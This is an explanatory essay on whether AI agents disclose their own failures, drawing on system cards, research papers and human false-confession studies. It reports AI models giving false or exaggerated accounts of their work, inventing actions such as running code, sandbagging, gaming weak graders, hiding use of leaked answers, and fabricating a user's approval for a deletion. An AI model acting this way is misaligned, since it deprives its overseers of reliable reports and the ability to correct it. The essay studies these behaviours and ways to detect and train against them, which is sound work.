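Most of these tests involved only a few steps. In a long project, an agent may meet dozens of problems and has to decide which to report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 800 attempts at research tasks by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The final reports did not match the record of the work in 60.5% of attempts and contained exaggerated claims in 78.1%. In 82.5% of attempts, the agent recognised a problem but did not correct it.

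These percentages are not comparable with the rates for single replies, because one mismatch anywhere in a long project is enough to count. But they make it hard to attribute every misleading report to a failure to notice problems. If 82.5% of attempts had a known but uncorrected problem and 60.5% had a misleading report, at least 43% had both. However, the known problem may not have been the one missing from the report, and an agent can disclose a problem without correcting it.

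Anthropic has tested more directly what models choose to mention. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a pre-release test in which a model received the record of a coding job and an open-ended request to summarise the work. The job had obvious failures, such as tests that did not pass. Some requests included praise for a great job. The researchers picked records in which the original model had misled the user, to make a dishonest summary more likely.

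Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing figures from the card, gives rates of 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Mythos 5. The rate fell greatly within a few generations of models, so concealment at the old rate was not inevitable. However, the records described another model's work and were shorter than those of real jobs with similar failures.

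Anthropic used Claude to look for problems in 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished Mythos 5 by its own staff. In 16 (about 2%), Mythos 5 reported work as done or verified when it was not. In another 41, it stated an unverified guess as fact. The true numbers may be higher, since a reviewer that reads only the transcript can miss a false claim that nobody later tested.

### Defending an invented action

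A false report matters less if the model corrects it when asked. In 2025 Transluce, a research lab that studies AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found that the model often claimed to have done things it had not done, such as running code, and then defended these claims. In one example, summarized on SegmentFault, a site for programmers, o3 said it had timed a program outside ChatGPT on a laptop that did not exist. It described the laptop as a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory and no other heavy programs open, and said it had copied the numbers into its answer. When asked for a random prime number, o3 again described steps it had not taken, and then justified its errors. Transluce found similar inventions in OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini.

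A person who described a laptop in such detail would almost certainly be lying, but Transluce itself raised another possibility for o3. The model did not keep its private reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had obtained a number, it might have had no record of this. It would then produce a likely answer, and programmers in the human writing it had learned from often describe their computer when asked how they timed something. This could explain the invented detail, but it does not excuse the first claim to have run the code, and an honest model would have replied that it didn't know.

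The examples in the June card went differently. After changing a tool that produced revenue reports, Mythos 5 told the user that the work was "verified end-to-end". It had run several checks but never the tool itself, which failed as soon as the user tried it. The model then admitted that it had based its claim on the other checks alone. In another case, it reported that two stored passwords could be confused with each other. When a user asked whether there was any proof, the model looked at the test session, found no activity in it, and said that its wording had implied an observation when "we never looked".

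Models often accept blame too readily, so an admission like this is not reliable by itself. Here the records supported it, with the error message the user had in the first case and the empty session in the second. But both corrections came only after a user ran into trouble or became suspicious, and a busy user might have done neither.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than previous models did. But it was less honest under pressure, and it more often followed instructions to assert something it knew was false if it judged the harm to be low. In a rare case during internal use, the model needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it made up a quotation in which the user appeared to give permission. This goes beyond leaving out a failure, because anyone who later investigated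 the deletion would find false evidence that a person had approved it.

### Do models protect themselves?

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) describes an experiment on shared work that at first looked like good evidence that models hide failures to protect themselves, as a witness might stay silent to save his job. The evidence looked weaker once Arslan examined it more closely. He simulated a supply chain with six steps, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. One agent handled each step and filed a report. He planted a fault at one of the first five steps and checked whether agents that reported a problem named the right origin. In some versions one company ran the whole chain, and in others three or six companies shared it.

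| Model and number of companies | Correct when the fault began in the agent's own company | Correct when it began in another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, three companies | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, six companies | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three companies | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, six companies | 18.5% | 63.8% |

With six companies, a fault in an agent's own company is always a fault at its own step, so agents that seemed to be sparing their company may have been responding to their place in the chain. An agent at the faulty step sees the fault in the material it receives and naturally concludes that it came from further up the chain. An agent two steps later is in a different position, whatever its company.

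Arslan therefore looked at the version with only one company, where no agent had a rival to blame. Among agents one step after the fault, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending only on where in the chain the fault was. The company boundary explained nothing once he took position into account, since accuracy at the same position was almost the same with one company as with three: 97.7% and 97.6% at one position, 5.4% and 1.6% at another, and 16.4% and 17.3% at a third.

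Such a pattern can arise without any loyalty. When a required record was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first step 95% of the time. An agent that always blames the first step will correctly identify faults that began there but blame the wrong step for all of its own, unless it handles the first step itself.

Arslan's result is a good reason to check an agent's position and the information available to it before accusing it of shifting blame. It is weaker evidence that models never protect themselves, because the agents gained nothing by sparing their company and both models were small.

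Another Anthropic test is closer to the human case because it varies how bad the disclosure looks. Anthropic gave Claude models problems to solve on its internal systems and left the answers where a model could come across them. When asked directly in a follow-up message, models that had seen the answers admitted it in the vast majority of cases. But when the instructions included a statement that using leaked answers was "cheating", every Claude model became less likely to mention them in its final explanation. Even when explicitly told to report any leak, Mythos 5 failed to do so about a quarter of the time.

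People also report less when an admission carries a heavier penalty, but the models' silence may partly have a more innocent explanation. A model told that using the answers is cheating may try to ignore them and work out the problem itself, which would give it less reason to mention them. Anthropic found a few cases of models reasoning about how to ignore leaked data. The models' readiness to confess when asked also fits poorly with a model trying to protect itself, although it would fit one that had learned to satisfy the latest request.

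Researchers have also searched Mythos 5's internal activity for signs that it represented its account as false, using a tool that turns this activity into short descriptions in ordinary language. In one test, a user asked about an image that had been replaced by a placeholder, and the model described the missing image in detail. The tool's descriptions repeatedly referred to fabrication. In another case, a coding agent found the finished solution in the project's history, used it, and didn't mention this in its report. The tool's output referred to reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice.

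Anthropic warns that this tool can itself invent things, and that its descriptions do not prove that the model was reasoning about fabrication. Still, it is hard to explain the cases by saying the model didn't notice its failures, and a line for declaring OK or FAILED would not necessarily prevent them. A model could also know that its account is false without wanting to avoid punishment. The coding agent had recognised that its task would be graded, and a model would learn to write clean reports if such reports had earned high scores.

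## Training models to disclose failures without penalty

OpenAI has tried asking agents to admit failures in a separate text with its own score, so that it can reward admissions without teaching them to give up early. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this text a confession.

### A second report with its own score

The model first answers the user as usual, and a grader scores the answer. A system message then prompts the model to write a confession. In the confession, the model lists the objectives a good answer should have met, such as the instructions in the request, and assesses whether its answer met each one. It also lists any uncertainties, conflicts and judgement calls. A language model judge scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession changes the score for the original answer.

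In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. In its private reasoning, the model noted that exact counts would be hard to guarantee and that it should approximate. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. A grader that is bad at counting could easily accept these labels. In its confession, the model reported meeting the objective about the sport but not the one about sentence length, and mentioned the labels.

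Barak and colleagues compare this training to an anonymous tip line on which a model can turn itself in. The terms are more generous than a real tip line's, because a model that cheated keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for admitting it.

### What each choice earns

Barak and colleagues illustrate the incentives with a hard programming task graded by automatic tests. The model has a 10% chance of passing honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more on average. They also assume that the confession judge accepts a false denial 50% of the time. To complete the example, suppose the judge credits a truthful report 80% of the time and each reward is worth 1 point.

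| What the model does | Average total with separate rewards | Average total if confessing to cheating forfeits the task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and confesses | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Makes an honest attempt and reports it truthfully | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.9 |

With separate rewards, a model that has cheated does better to confess. If confessing costs it the task reward, it does better to deny. More generally, let t be the average reward from cheating, c the chance that the judge credits a true confession, and d the chance that it credits a false denial. With separate rewards, confessing pays when

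t + c > t + d

which is true whenever c is greater than d. The reward from cheating cancels out, so the model has as much reason to admit a very profitable cheat as a trivial one. If a confession forfeits the task reward, confessing pays only when

c > t + d

and the more the cheating earned, the harder it is to get an admission. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which penalising shortcuts that a model discussed openly in its reasoning roughly tripled the share it took without mentioning them, from 11.2% to 36.4%.

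Separate rewards do not discourage the cheating itself. In the example, the model still earns 0.4 points more on the task by cheating than by attempting it honestly, and it can earn the same confession reward either way. Like use immunity for people, the arrangement encourages candour without deterring the conduct. Barak and colleagues accept this limit and describe confessions as a way to report misbehaviour after it happens.

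Forfeiture could deter cheating, but only with a much better judge. In the example, an honest attempt becomes the best choice once the judge rejects more than 60% of false denials. A developer with a judge that good at recognising cheating might use it to grade the original task instead.

Developers can also act on a confession without taking back the reward. If a model admits that it passed a test by exploiting a flaw, they can fix the test so that the same exploit is not rewarded again. A person who foresaw this might keep quiet to continue using the flaw. A model rewarded separately for each attempt has little reason to hide the flaw, although a model that planned across many attempts might hide it.

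### Confessing to a weak judge

The argument for separate rewards requires that a true confession convince the judge more often than a lie does (c > d). Barak and colleagues expect this because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a convincing lie, and the truth is easier to check. If a model admits that it wrote the expected test results directly into a long program, the judge can check that one claim instead of considering everything that might be wrong with the program.

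They tested this by using a weak model to judge both answers and confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, as in the chef's letter, and the judge was poor at counting. During training, the model learned to fool the judge, which caught fewer of the answers that broke the rules, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. The judge could confirm a wrong word count that the model had pointed out, even though it could not reliably find one by itself.

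This is good evidence about cheats that are easy to explain, but subtler ones may be different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has tampered with a measurement so cleverly that the judge would notice only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand and reject a truthful explanation 10% of the time. A confession that admits a few small faults and omits the tampering would then earn the reward 99% of the time, and a complete one 90%. Training would favour the incomplete confession, which works like a witness's admission of a small lapse to draw attention away from a large one.

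The developer could penalise omissions that the judge finds. But with a 1% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be more than nine times the reward before the complete confession had the higher expected reward. A penalty that large would also encourage the model to admit to anything the judge might conceivably object to. Making the judge stronger, for example by giving it more computing time than the model had, would avoid that side effect.

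### Where confessions improved and where they did not

Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after training, using tests that differed from the training tasks. Each test targeted one kind of misbehaviour, and a separate judge sorted the confessions by how they addressed it. If the model had misbehaved, a good confession had to name an objective that the model had failed to meet because of the misbehaviour. Mentioning the problem among the uncertainties did not count.

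After training, models that had misbehaved gave more of these full admissions and were less likely to say only that they were unsure. Models that had done nothing wrong usually claimed good behaviour or did not raise the subject even before training, and training changed this little. The increase in real admissions therefore does not seem to come from a general tendency to confess, an obvious worry with models that already apologise too much.

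Results varied between tests and got worse in one, which concerned sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The test gave the model a reason to sandbag by stating that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the inadequate confessions after training, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not explain that it had done so to stay below the limit.

Barak and colleagues describe these cases as borderline, which is fair if the question is whether the model admitted doing something wrong. They are more serious for an investigator, who can already see from the scores that the answers were wrong and needs the model's account mainly to explain why. An engineer who received only the first half of the admission might conclude that the model was bad at the subject.

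Models were also more likely to miss a failure that came from confusion than one they had caused on purpose. A model that misread an instruction will probably use the same misreading to assess its answer. High rates of confession to deliberate cheating are therefore a poor guide to how often a model will report an ordinary mistake. Rewarding honesty can't give a model knowledge it lacks, so a list of what counts as a failure, like the one that came with the OK or FAILED declaration, may help more.

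Developers can also read a model's private reasoning, which Barak and colleagues see as complementary to confessions. A confession follows a fixed form and may miss a problem nobody thought to ask about, while the reasoning might reveal it. But future models may not reason in readable text, and confessions also worked for models that wrote no reasoning. When OpenAI gave confessions to a monitor, a program that tries to detect what influenced an answer, the monitor often did worse than one that read the reasoning, though the confessions helped in some tests. Many of these tests looked for the influence of a hint or a bias, which a model has no particular reason to list as a failure.

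The judge can grade a confession without an answer key, so OpenAI can ask for confessions in all its ordinary training tasks. This is useful because a model asked to confess only in obvious tests of honesty might learn to be candid only in those tests.

### Learning to admit a wrong answer

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, used examples instead of rewards to teach a model to admit wrong answers, a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They put each of 385 high-school questions into two short conversations, one where the assistant answers correctly and one where it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies truthfully. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate the assistant's replies in all 770 conversations, so the model learned to give some wrong answers as well as to admit them.

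None of the training examples involved a secret. Li and colleagues then gave the model longer tasks in which its instructions sometimes contained a second, hidden objective and an order never to reveal it. After each task, they asked whether it had a hidden objective. GPT-4.1 always denied having one before the training and almost always admitted it afterwards. The trained model made false admissions in 0 to 1% of cases with no hidden objective, and the F1 score rose from 0 to 0.98.

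F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of admissions that are true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits to having:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose three models each do 100 tasks with a hidden objective and 100 without.

| Model | True admissions | False admissions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everything | 0 | 0 | nothing to measure | 0 | 0 |
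| Admits everything | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Is nearly always right | 97 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

When half the tasks have a hidden objective, a model that admits to one on every task scores 0.67, although its answers are useless. The 0.98 is a strong result by comparison, but it depends on that even split. Hidden objectives should be far less common in ordinary use. If one task in 1,000 had one, and the model admitted 97% of them and made false admissions in 1% of the other tasks, 100,000 tasks would produce 97 true admissions and 999 false ones, so fewer than one admission in ten would be true. With a false admission rate of 0.1%, about half would be true.

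An admission also reveals what the model was told to do, even if the model didn't do it. The model carried out its hidden objective in 45% to 100% of runs, varying by task, and its answers to the researchers did not depend on whether it had succeeded. An investigator would therefore know what to look for in the log, but would still need the log to establish whether the model had carried out the objective. The training did not make the model noticeably less likely to carry out the hidden objective or to get past a monitor. Like OpenAI's confessions, it changed only what the model disclosed afterwards.

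The hidden objectives were also written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat something it could still read. An objective a model learned during training might be harder to draw out, because the model may be unable to describe it. Li and colleagues mention this limit.

The training may have produced some of the admissions by making the model less obedient. The order to keep the secret came from the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. In a separate test where a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt 72% of the time before the training and 61% afterwards. The researchers think this drop probably contributed to the admissions but was not their main cause. That seems right, because an 11-point drop could hardly explain a change from no admissions to nearly complete ones.

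### Practising on its own mistakes

Li and colleagues varied the training examples to find out why such simple ones had worked. In one version, the researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves and trained the model only to admit them, not to produce them. The model then revealed no details of its hidden objectives, and on two of the four tasks it was much less likely to admit having one. It seems to learn more from admitting its own mistakes.

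Another version used hard questions to which GPT-4.1 kept giving the same wrong answer, presumably because it believed that answer. Training the model to call these answers false removed most of the benefit, while training it to call them true brought much of the benefit back. The training apparently teaches a model to report what it believes, so a factually correct admission helps much less when it contradicts the model's belief.

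When raters reward a model for apologizing for a fault it has good reason to think it did not commit, they may be teaching it that admissions are meant to please the listener. Li and colleagues did not test apologies, but their experiment suggests that such training could also make a model's true admissions less reliable.

Another side effect of the training was that the model often gave short answers without reasoning, which lowered its scores on difficult tests until the researchers told it to reason step by step. A developer could avoid both this and the disobedience by leaving the working model unchanged and training a separate copy to answer questions about the original's work. When the researchers tried this, the copy was slightly worse at detecting hidden objectives and considerably worse at describing them.

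### More honest or only more thorough?

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic has studied similar training, compared the methods and distinguished two ways they might work. Training could correct a model's dishonest answers directly, or it could create a separate channel for honest answers, free from the pressure to please a grader. Self-report fine-tuning relies on the first, while OpenAI's confessions are meant to use both.

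Marks's group tried both in a study by Wang and colleagues that Anthropic published in November 2025. The study covered 32 dishonest test models, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a regular summary of new research. Training a model to report its own deception in ordinary conversation raised its average honesty from 27% to 52% across five settings unlike those in the training. In three of the five, the researchers had first trained the model to lie about something unrelated to the honesty training. The increase suggests that the honesty training carried over to new subjects, but the models were still dishonest almost half the time.

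Wang and colleagues tried to give models a separate channel for honesty by training them to be honest inside a marked block of text. They also tried giving the block a distinctive style and training the assistant to lie outside it in reply to the same questions. None of this worked better than general honesty training with the block added only when the researchers questioned the models. Models told the same lies inside the block that they told outside it. Marks still thinks a separate channel could work, because models often write things in their private reasoning that they leave out of their answers.

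Marks doubts OpenAI's results mainly because honesty training should help only where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. In Li's experiment, GPT-4.1 was already honest when it only had to admit to wrong answers written for it, and training on those admissions alone did little. OpenAI's model also confessed fairly well before confession training, and the tests gave it no clear reason to lie in a confession. OpenAI's researchers examined the inadequate confessions from before training and found none in which the model had intentionally left something out. Marks concluded that the training probably made confessions more thorough and competent, but not necessarily more honest.

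Barak and Gabriel Wu, who worked on the confessions, accepted much of this but would not rule out an improvement in honesty. Wu pointed to the word-count experiment, in which the model learned to fool the judge but still confessed more accurately during training. Marks replied that the experiment needed a comparison with a model that had learned the same trick without confession training. Wu expected that model's confessions to be significantly less accurate, Barak expected them not to improve, and Marks thought they would not get worse and might improve. Without that comparison, the experiment is better evidence that a weak judge can reward accurate confessions than that the reward prevented lies.

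A more thorough account is useful to a user who wants to know why a task failed, whatever caused the improvement. The cause matters more when a model has something to hide, because better checking would help a careless model find its mistakes but would not make a deceptive one disclose them.

### A separate honest persona

Newer work makes a separate channel look more promising. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) added a small set of extra parameters to a model and switched them on only after it had answered. The model then reviewed its answer as an "honest persona". The extra parameters were off while the model did its work, so training the persona could not change that work. A developer could therefore make the reviewer very cautious without making the assistant worse.

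They tested the persona on a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward and to deny doing so. One quirk was that the reward favoured answers with irrelevant figures for a country's population. The model never admitted exploiting a quirk without the persona, but with it the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited one and correctly passed 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary Llama model, which had no information about the quirks, flagged only 46.1% of the same bad answers. The persona therefore seems to have drawn on knowledge that the altered model had and the ordinary one lacked.

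The 4.7% false-alarm rate is too high for an admission to count as proof where cheating is rare. It is also unclear how much the separate persona contributed. Dietz and colleagues used thousands of training examples about many kinds of misbehaviour, and the same examples written as ordinary follow-up questions might have made the model just as honest.

Other results are less encouraging about how well such training generalises. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to recognise lies told by open models. On kinds of lie that differed from the training examples, the trained detectors barely beat models that were only given instructions, and larger models given only instructions often did better than the detectors. Detecting a lie is a different task from admitting one, but a developer who trains a model to confess must also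 prepare it for lies that nobody has foreseen.

It is also uncertain whether models trained to lie are actually lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might repeat the claim by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found only limited evidence, for most of them, that the models believed the opposite of what they said. If the same is true of some models in Wang's study, part of the apparent dishonesty that remained after training may have been sincere error, which honesty training would not remove.

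*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied models that Chinese developers had trained to censor political topics, instead of making models lie for the experiment. Two Qwen3 models often made false statements about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answered the same questions correctly, so they evidently had the knowledge. Honesty training on unrelated topics, using material adapted from Wang and colleagues, was among the more reliable ways to get true answers, though no method removed all the false ones. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, the censored models did nearly as well as an uncensored model, even for falsehoods they had just produced.

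## How questions shape the answers of people and models

The censored models often correctly labelled their own false statements as false when researchers asked them to, so what a model discloses depends partly on the question. A questioner who seems certain can also get an innocent person to admit a fault, and some people come to believe what they have admitted.

### The computer that always crashed

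In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, Kassin and Kiechel (1996) gave 75 students a reaction-time task on a computer and warned them that pressing the ALT key would crash it and destroy the data. About a minute later the computer crashed by design, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. None of the students had pressed it, and all of them at first denied doing so. The experimenter then asked for a signed confession.

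Students worked at 43 or 67 items a minute. A fellow student who was secretly helping the researchers told some of them that she had seen them hit the key and told others that she had not. Afterwards, a second helper, posing as the next participant, asked what had happened. Their replies helped distinguish students who had signed just to end the matter from those who now believed they had hit the key.

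| Pace and witness | Signed | Believed they had done it | Made up details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no witness | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast, no witness | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow, witness | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast, witness | 100% | 65% | 35% |

Each group had only about 19 students, so the individual percentages are rough, but chance can't explain the gap between 35% and 100%. A person typing fast cannot be sure where every finger went, and so relies on what a confident witness says. An operator who has just been through a quick and confusing emergency is in a similar position when a supervisor insists that he must have skipped a step.

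One criticism is that the students lost nothing by signing. Horselenberg, Merckelbach and Josephs (2003), in *Individual differences and false confessions*, therefore told each of 34 students that signing would cut her fee from $10 to $2. The forbidden key was now SHIFT, and the experimenter herself claimed to have seen the student press it. Even so, 27 signed. None of the students' earlier test scores for compliance, suggestibility and tendency to fantasise predicted who would sign.

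In this version 19 students gave details of when, why or how they had hit the key, a much larger share than the 9% who did so overall in 1996. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since the original researchers asked students to recollect how the crash had happened, while Horselenberg and colleagues asked what could have happened. Investigators who invite speculation, as the US Air Force's safety boards did, therefore need to record it separately from what the witness remembers.

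False confession rates in experiments vary a good deal with the set-up. Rassin and Israëls (2014), in *False Confessions in the Lab*, reviewed 21 experiments and found an average rate of 45%, ranging from 4% to 100%. In a computer-crash study by Kassin and Perillo, described in PBS's *Study Offers Disturbing False Confession Insights*, about a quarter of innocent participants confessed after only an accusation.

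A student who loses $8 risks far less than a suspect or a pilot. Rassin and Israëls reply that the pressure in a laboratory is also far weaker than in a police station. They cite a European survey in which 375 of 2,726 young adults whom police had questioned (13.8%) said they had once confessed falsely, though nobody could check. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13% of the more than 3,600 people in a US register of exonerations had confessed. That is the share of known wrongful convictions that involved a confession, so it doesn't measure how often interviews produce false ones.

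### What an offer of leniency does

The computer experiments had no guilty participants, so they could not measure how often people confess truthfully. Russano and colleagues included guilty participants in a 2005 experiment. Students worked in pairs, and in some pairs a partner working for the researchers asked for forbidden help with a problem. Most students gave it. The experimenter later accused both guilty and innocent students of cheating, using one of four approaches. Rassin and Israëls report the results and divide the rate of true confessions by the rate of false ones, which they call the diagnostic value of a confession.

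| Approach | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation only | 46% | 6% | 7.7 |
| Offer to settle things quickly | 72% | 14% | 5.1 |
| Playing down the offence | 81% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 |

These results matter for any scheme that reduces punishment to encourage candour. The offer of leniency raised true confessions by more than half but more than doubled false ones, because it rewarded an admission whether or not it was true. NASA's reporting scheme avoids this problem because a pilot gets the same waiver whatever his report says. A prosecutor who drops a case because a pilot says he has learned his lesson is more like the experimenter who questioned the students, because the leniency depends on what the pilot says.

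Playing down an offence can lead someone to admit to something they did not do. A manager who says "anyone could have missed that, just tell me you missed it" probably means to be reassuring, but an operator who did not miss it may well agree.

### How investigators put their questions

Researchers usually distinguish three styles of interview. Accusatorial interviewers assume guilt from the start and want a confession. One police officer told Kassin that he did not worry about false confessions, "because I do not interrogate innocent people". Direct questioners simply ask whether the person did it. Information-gathering interviewers try to get a full account. They value a confession, but it is not their primary goal (Schell-Leugers et al., 2026).

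Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, pooled 29 laboratory studies. The odds of a false confession were 4.41 times as high in accusatorial interviews as in information-gathering ones. If 10% of innocent people confessed in an information-gathering interview, about 33% would confess in an accusatorial one, although the statistical uncertainty allows anything from 16% to 55%. Accusatorial interviews also seemed to produce fewer true confessions, though chance could explain that difference. The odds of a true confession were 2.43 times as high with information-gathering interviews as with direct questions, while the odds of a false one were about the same.

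Most participants were American college students, and Catlin and colleagues warn that journals may have favoured studies with striking results. The effect on false confessions is still large enough to take seriously, and it appears in comparisons with both other styles.

Britain, Norway, Australia and New Zealand have adopted an information-gathering interview method called PEACE. The letters stand for planning and preparation, engaging the person and explaining the rules, obtaining an account, closing the interview, and evaluating it. Safety investigators, who are not supposed to assign blame, generally work in a similar order.

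Suppose an investigator is interviewing a captain who landed too fast. She first explains that the purpose is to prevent another accident, and tells him who may later read or use what he says, which depends on the country's law. Knowing this may make him more careful, but a witness who discovers the risk only afterwards will warn his colleagues not to talk. She then asks him to describe the approach, starting wherever he likes, and does not interrupt. Next she asks specific questions that build on his own words: "You said it felt fast. What gave you that impression?" She leaves the recordings until last, so that he cannot fit his memory to them.

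Interviewers ask for free recall first because a specific question also gives information. A captain who is asked "Did you hear the second warning?" learns that there was a second warning. In an experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car crash remembered it as more severe when the question used "smash" rather than a milder word such as "hit".

Accusation can change people's answers even when they have nothing to hide. The students in Horselenberg and colleagues' experiment had first taken a standard test in which they heard a short story and answered 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. An examiner then firmly told all of them, whatever their answers, that they had made many mistakes and must answer again. On average they changed 5.8 of their 20 answers, though some changes may have been corrections.

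False admissions are hard to recognise. Catlin and colleagues describe a study in which prisoners recorded one confession to their real crime and one to a crime they had not committed. Police officers were no better than students at telling them apart, though they were more confident. An admission can also influence how experts read fingerprints and other physical evidence, so Kassin and colleagues want forensic examiners to work without knowing about it. Similarly, an accident team could have someone interpret the flight data before hearing what the pilots said.

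### Accusing, neutral and forced questions for models

Models also give in more often to a user who asserts something false than to one who only asks "Are you sure?" But a change in wording can alter a model's answers even when it applies no pressure. *PROOF* (2026) asked 18 models multiple-choice questions about facts, rewording the questions without changing the facts or the options. An instruction to be concise lowered one Qwen model's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points and raised that of an IBM Granite model by 14.8. False hints lowered accuracy more, by 33.2 points for a Mistral model. However, models usually did not adopt the answer suggested by the hint or other pressure, and many declined to answer or chose a different wrong option. An investigator who sees a model's account change after an accusation should therefore check whether it changed toward the accusation, and whether a harmless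 rewording changes it as much.

People tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models lean toward answering "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing a neutral choice between A and B with a yes-or-no question increased the number of "no" answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The paper did not test questions about a model's own conduct, but the same bias could mislead an investigator. A model might answer "no" to both "Did you delete the file?" and "Did you leave the file alone?" These answers contradict each other, so the investigator would have little reason to trust either.

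Answers also depend on whom the question is about. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine tests of behaviors such as lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer, and asked the models to predict how often they would do these things in various situations. When the models saw only a description, their predictions about themselves had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04 on average). Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did better, at 0.16. When the models saw the exact test questions, the figures rose to 0.24 and 0.28.

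In the six tests where the behaviour was harmful, models working from a description predicted a rate for themselves that was 15 percentage points lower than the rate they predicted for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B put its chance of abandoning a correct answer at 0% for every school subject, although it sometimes did abandon one. These low predictions resemble a self-protective distortion, but they may simply reflect how assistants describe themselves in the models' training text.

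Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's own answers predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves did. These answers were forecasts, whereas a model explaining a past failure often has a record to consult. The result is still a reason for caution about explanations that go beyond the record. A model that says it cut a corner to please the user may be repeating a general theory of how AI systems fail.

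Forced choices helped when models were asked which of two situations would make them misbehave more. Their answers reached a correlation of 0.22, perhaps because they could not deny everything by choosing either option. But forced choices were among the worst formats when models had to report a failed tool, probably because none of the options was true. A comparison between two situations normally has a true answer. A form for models should at least include the options "did not run" and "cannot tell".

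There is less evidence on the order of questions, but order should matter because a model's earlier answers become part of its input. If the first question gets the model to write that it deleted a file, its explanation of why will start from that statement, whether or not it is true. OpenAI's o3 kept defending actions it had made up earlier in a conversation. An investigator can start with an open request, as in a human interview, and can also ask each specific question in a separate copy of the conversation.

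### Promising a model no penalty

Investigators promise people protection so they will speak freely. It would be easy to write the same promise into a model's instructions, but it is hard to find an experiment that compares a model's account of a real failure with and without the promise.

Some related results suggest that the wording would have an effect. Anthropic's models disclosed leaked answers less often when their instructions described using those answers as cheating, so making an act sound worse can reduce disclosure. This does not show that a promise would increase disclosure.

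Blandfort and Pawar gave models something closer to confidentiality by using a list experiment. In this method, which survey researchers use for embarrassing subjects, a person says how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones, so nobody can tie them to any single admission. The method did not improve the models' answers in any of the cases where direct questions had failed, although the test was large enough to detect an improvement. If the models had been holding back an accurate answer to avoid being caught, deniability should have helped. Blandfort and Pawar say their experiments with incentives cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

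*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 11 models questions along with a scoring rule, such as 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong one. Under that rule, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Researchers could adapt this design to test whether a promise not to punish changes what a model reports. They could give a model the record of a failed job and tell it that its report would count against it, tell it that the report would not, or say nothing about consequences. They would also need to include jobs that had succeeded, because a promise not to punish can imply that there is something to confess, and a model that already apologises too readily might confess to a failure that never happened.

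### Credit and blame between partners

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared how 800 simulated agents and 764 people rated their responsibility for the outcome of the same game, using human data from an earlier study. Two partners each chose one of nine places to look for food. Places further out offered more food but a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result equally. Each partner then rated their own share of the responsibility from 0 to 1, as credit if they had got the food and as blame if the predator had caught them.

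People claimed more credit for success than blame for failure, by an average of 0.081. The agents showed a smaller bias of the same kind, 0.031, and it came from different partners.

| Partner | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the safer choice | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Made the riskier choice | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

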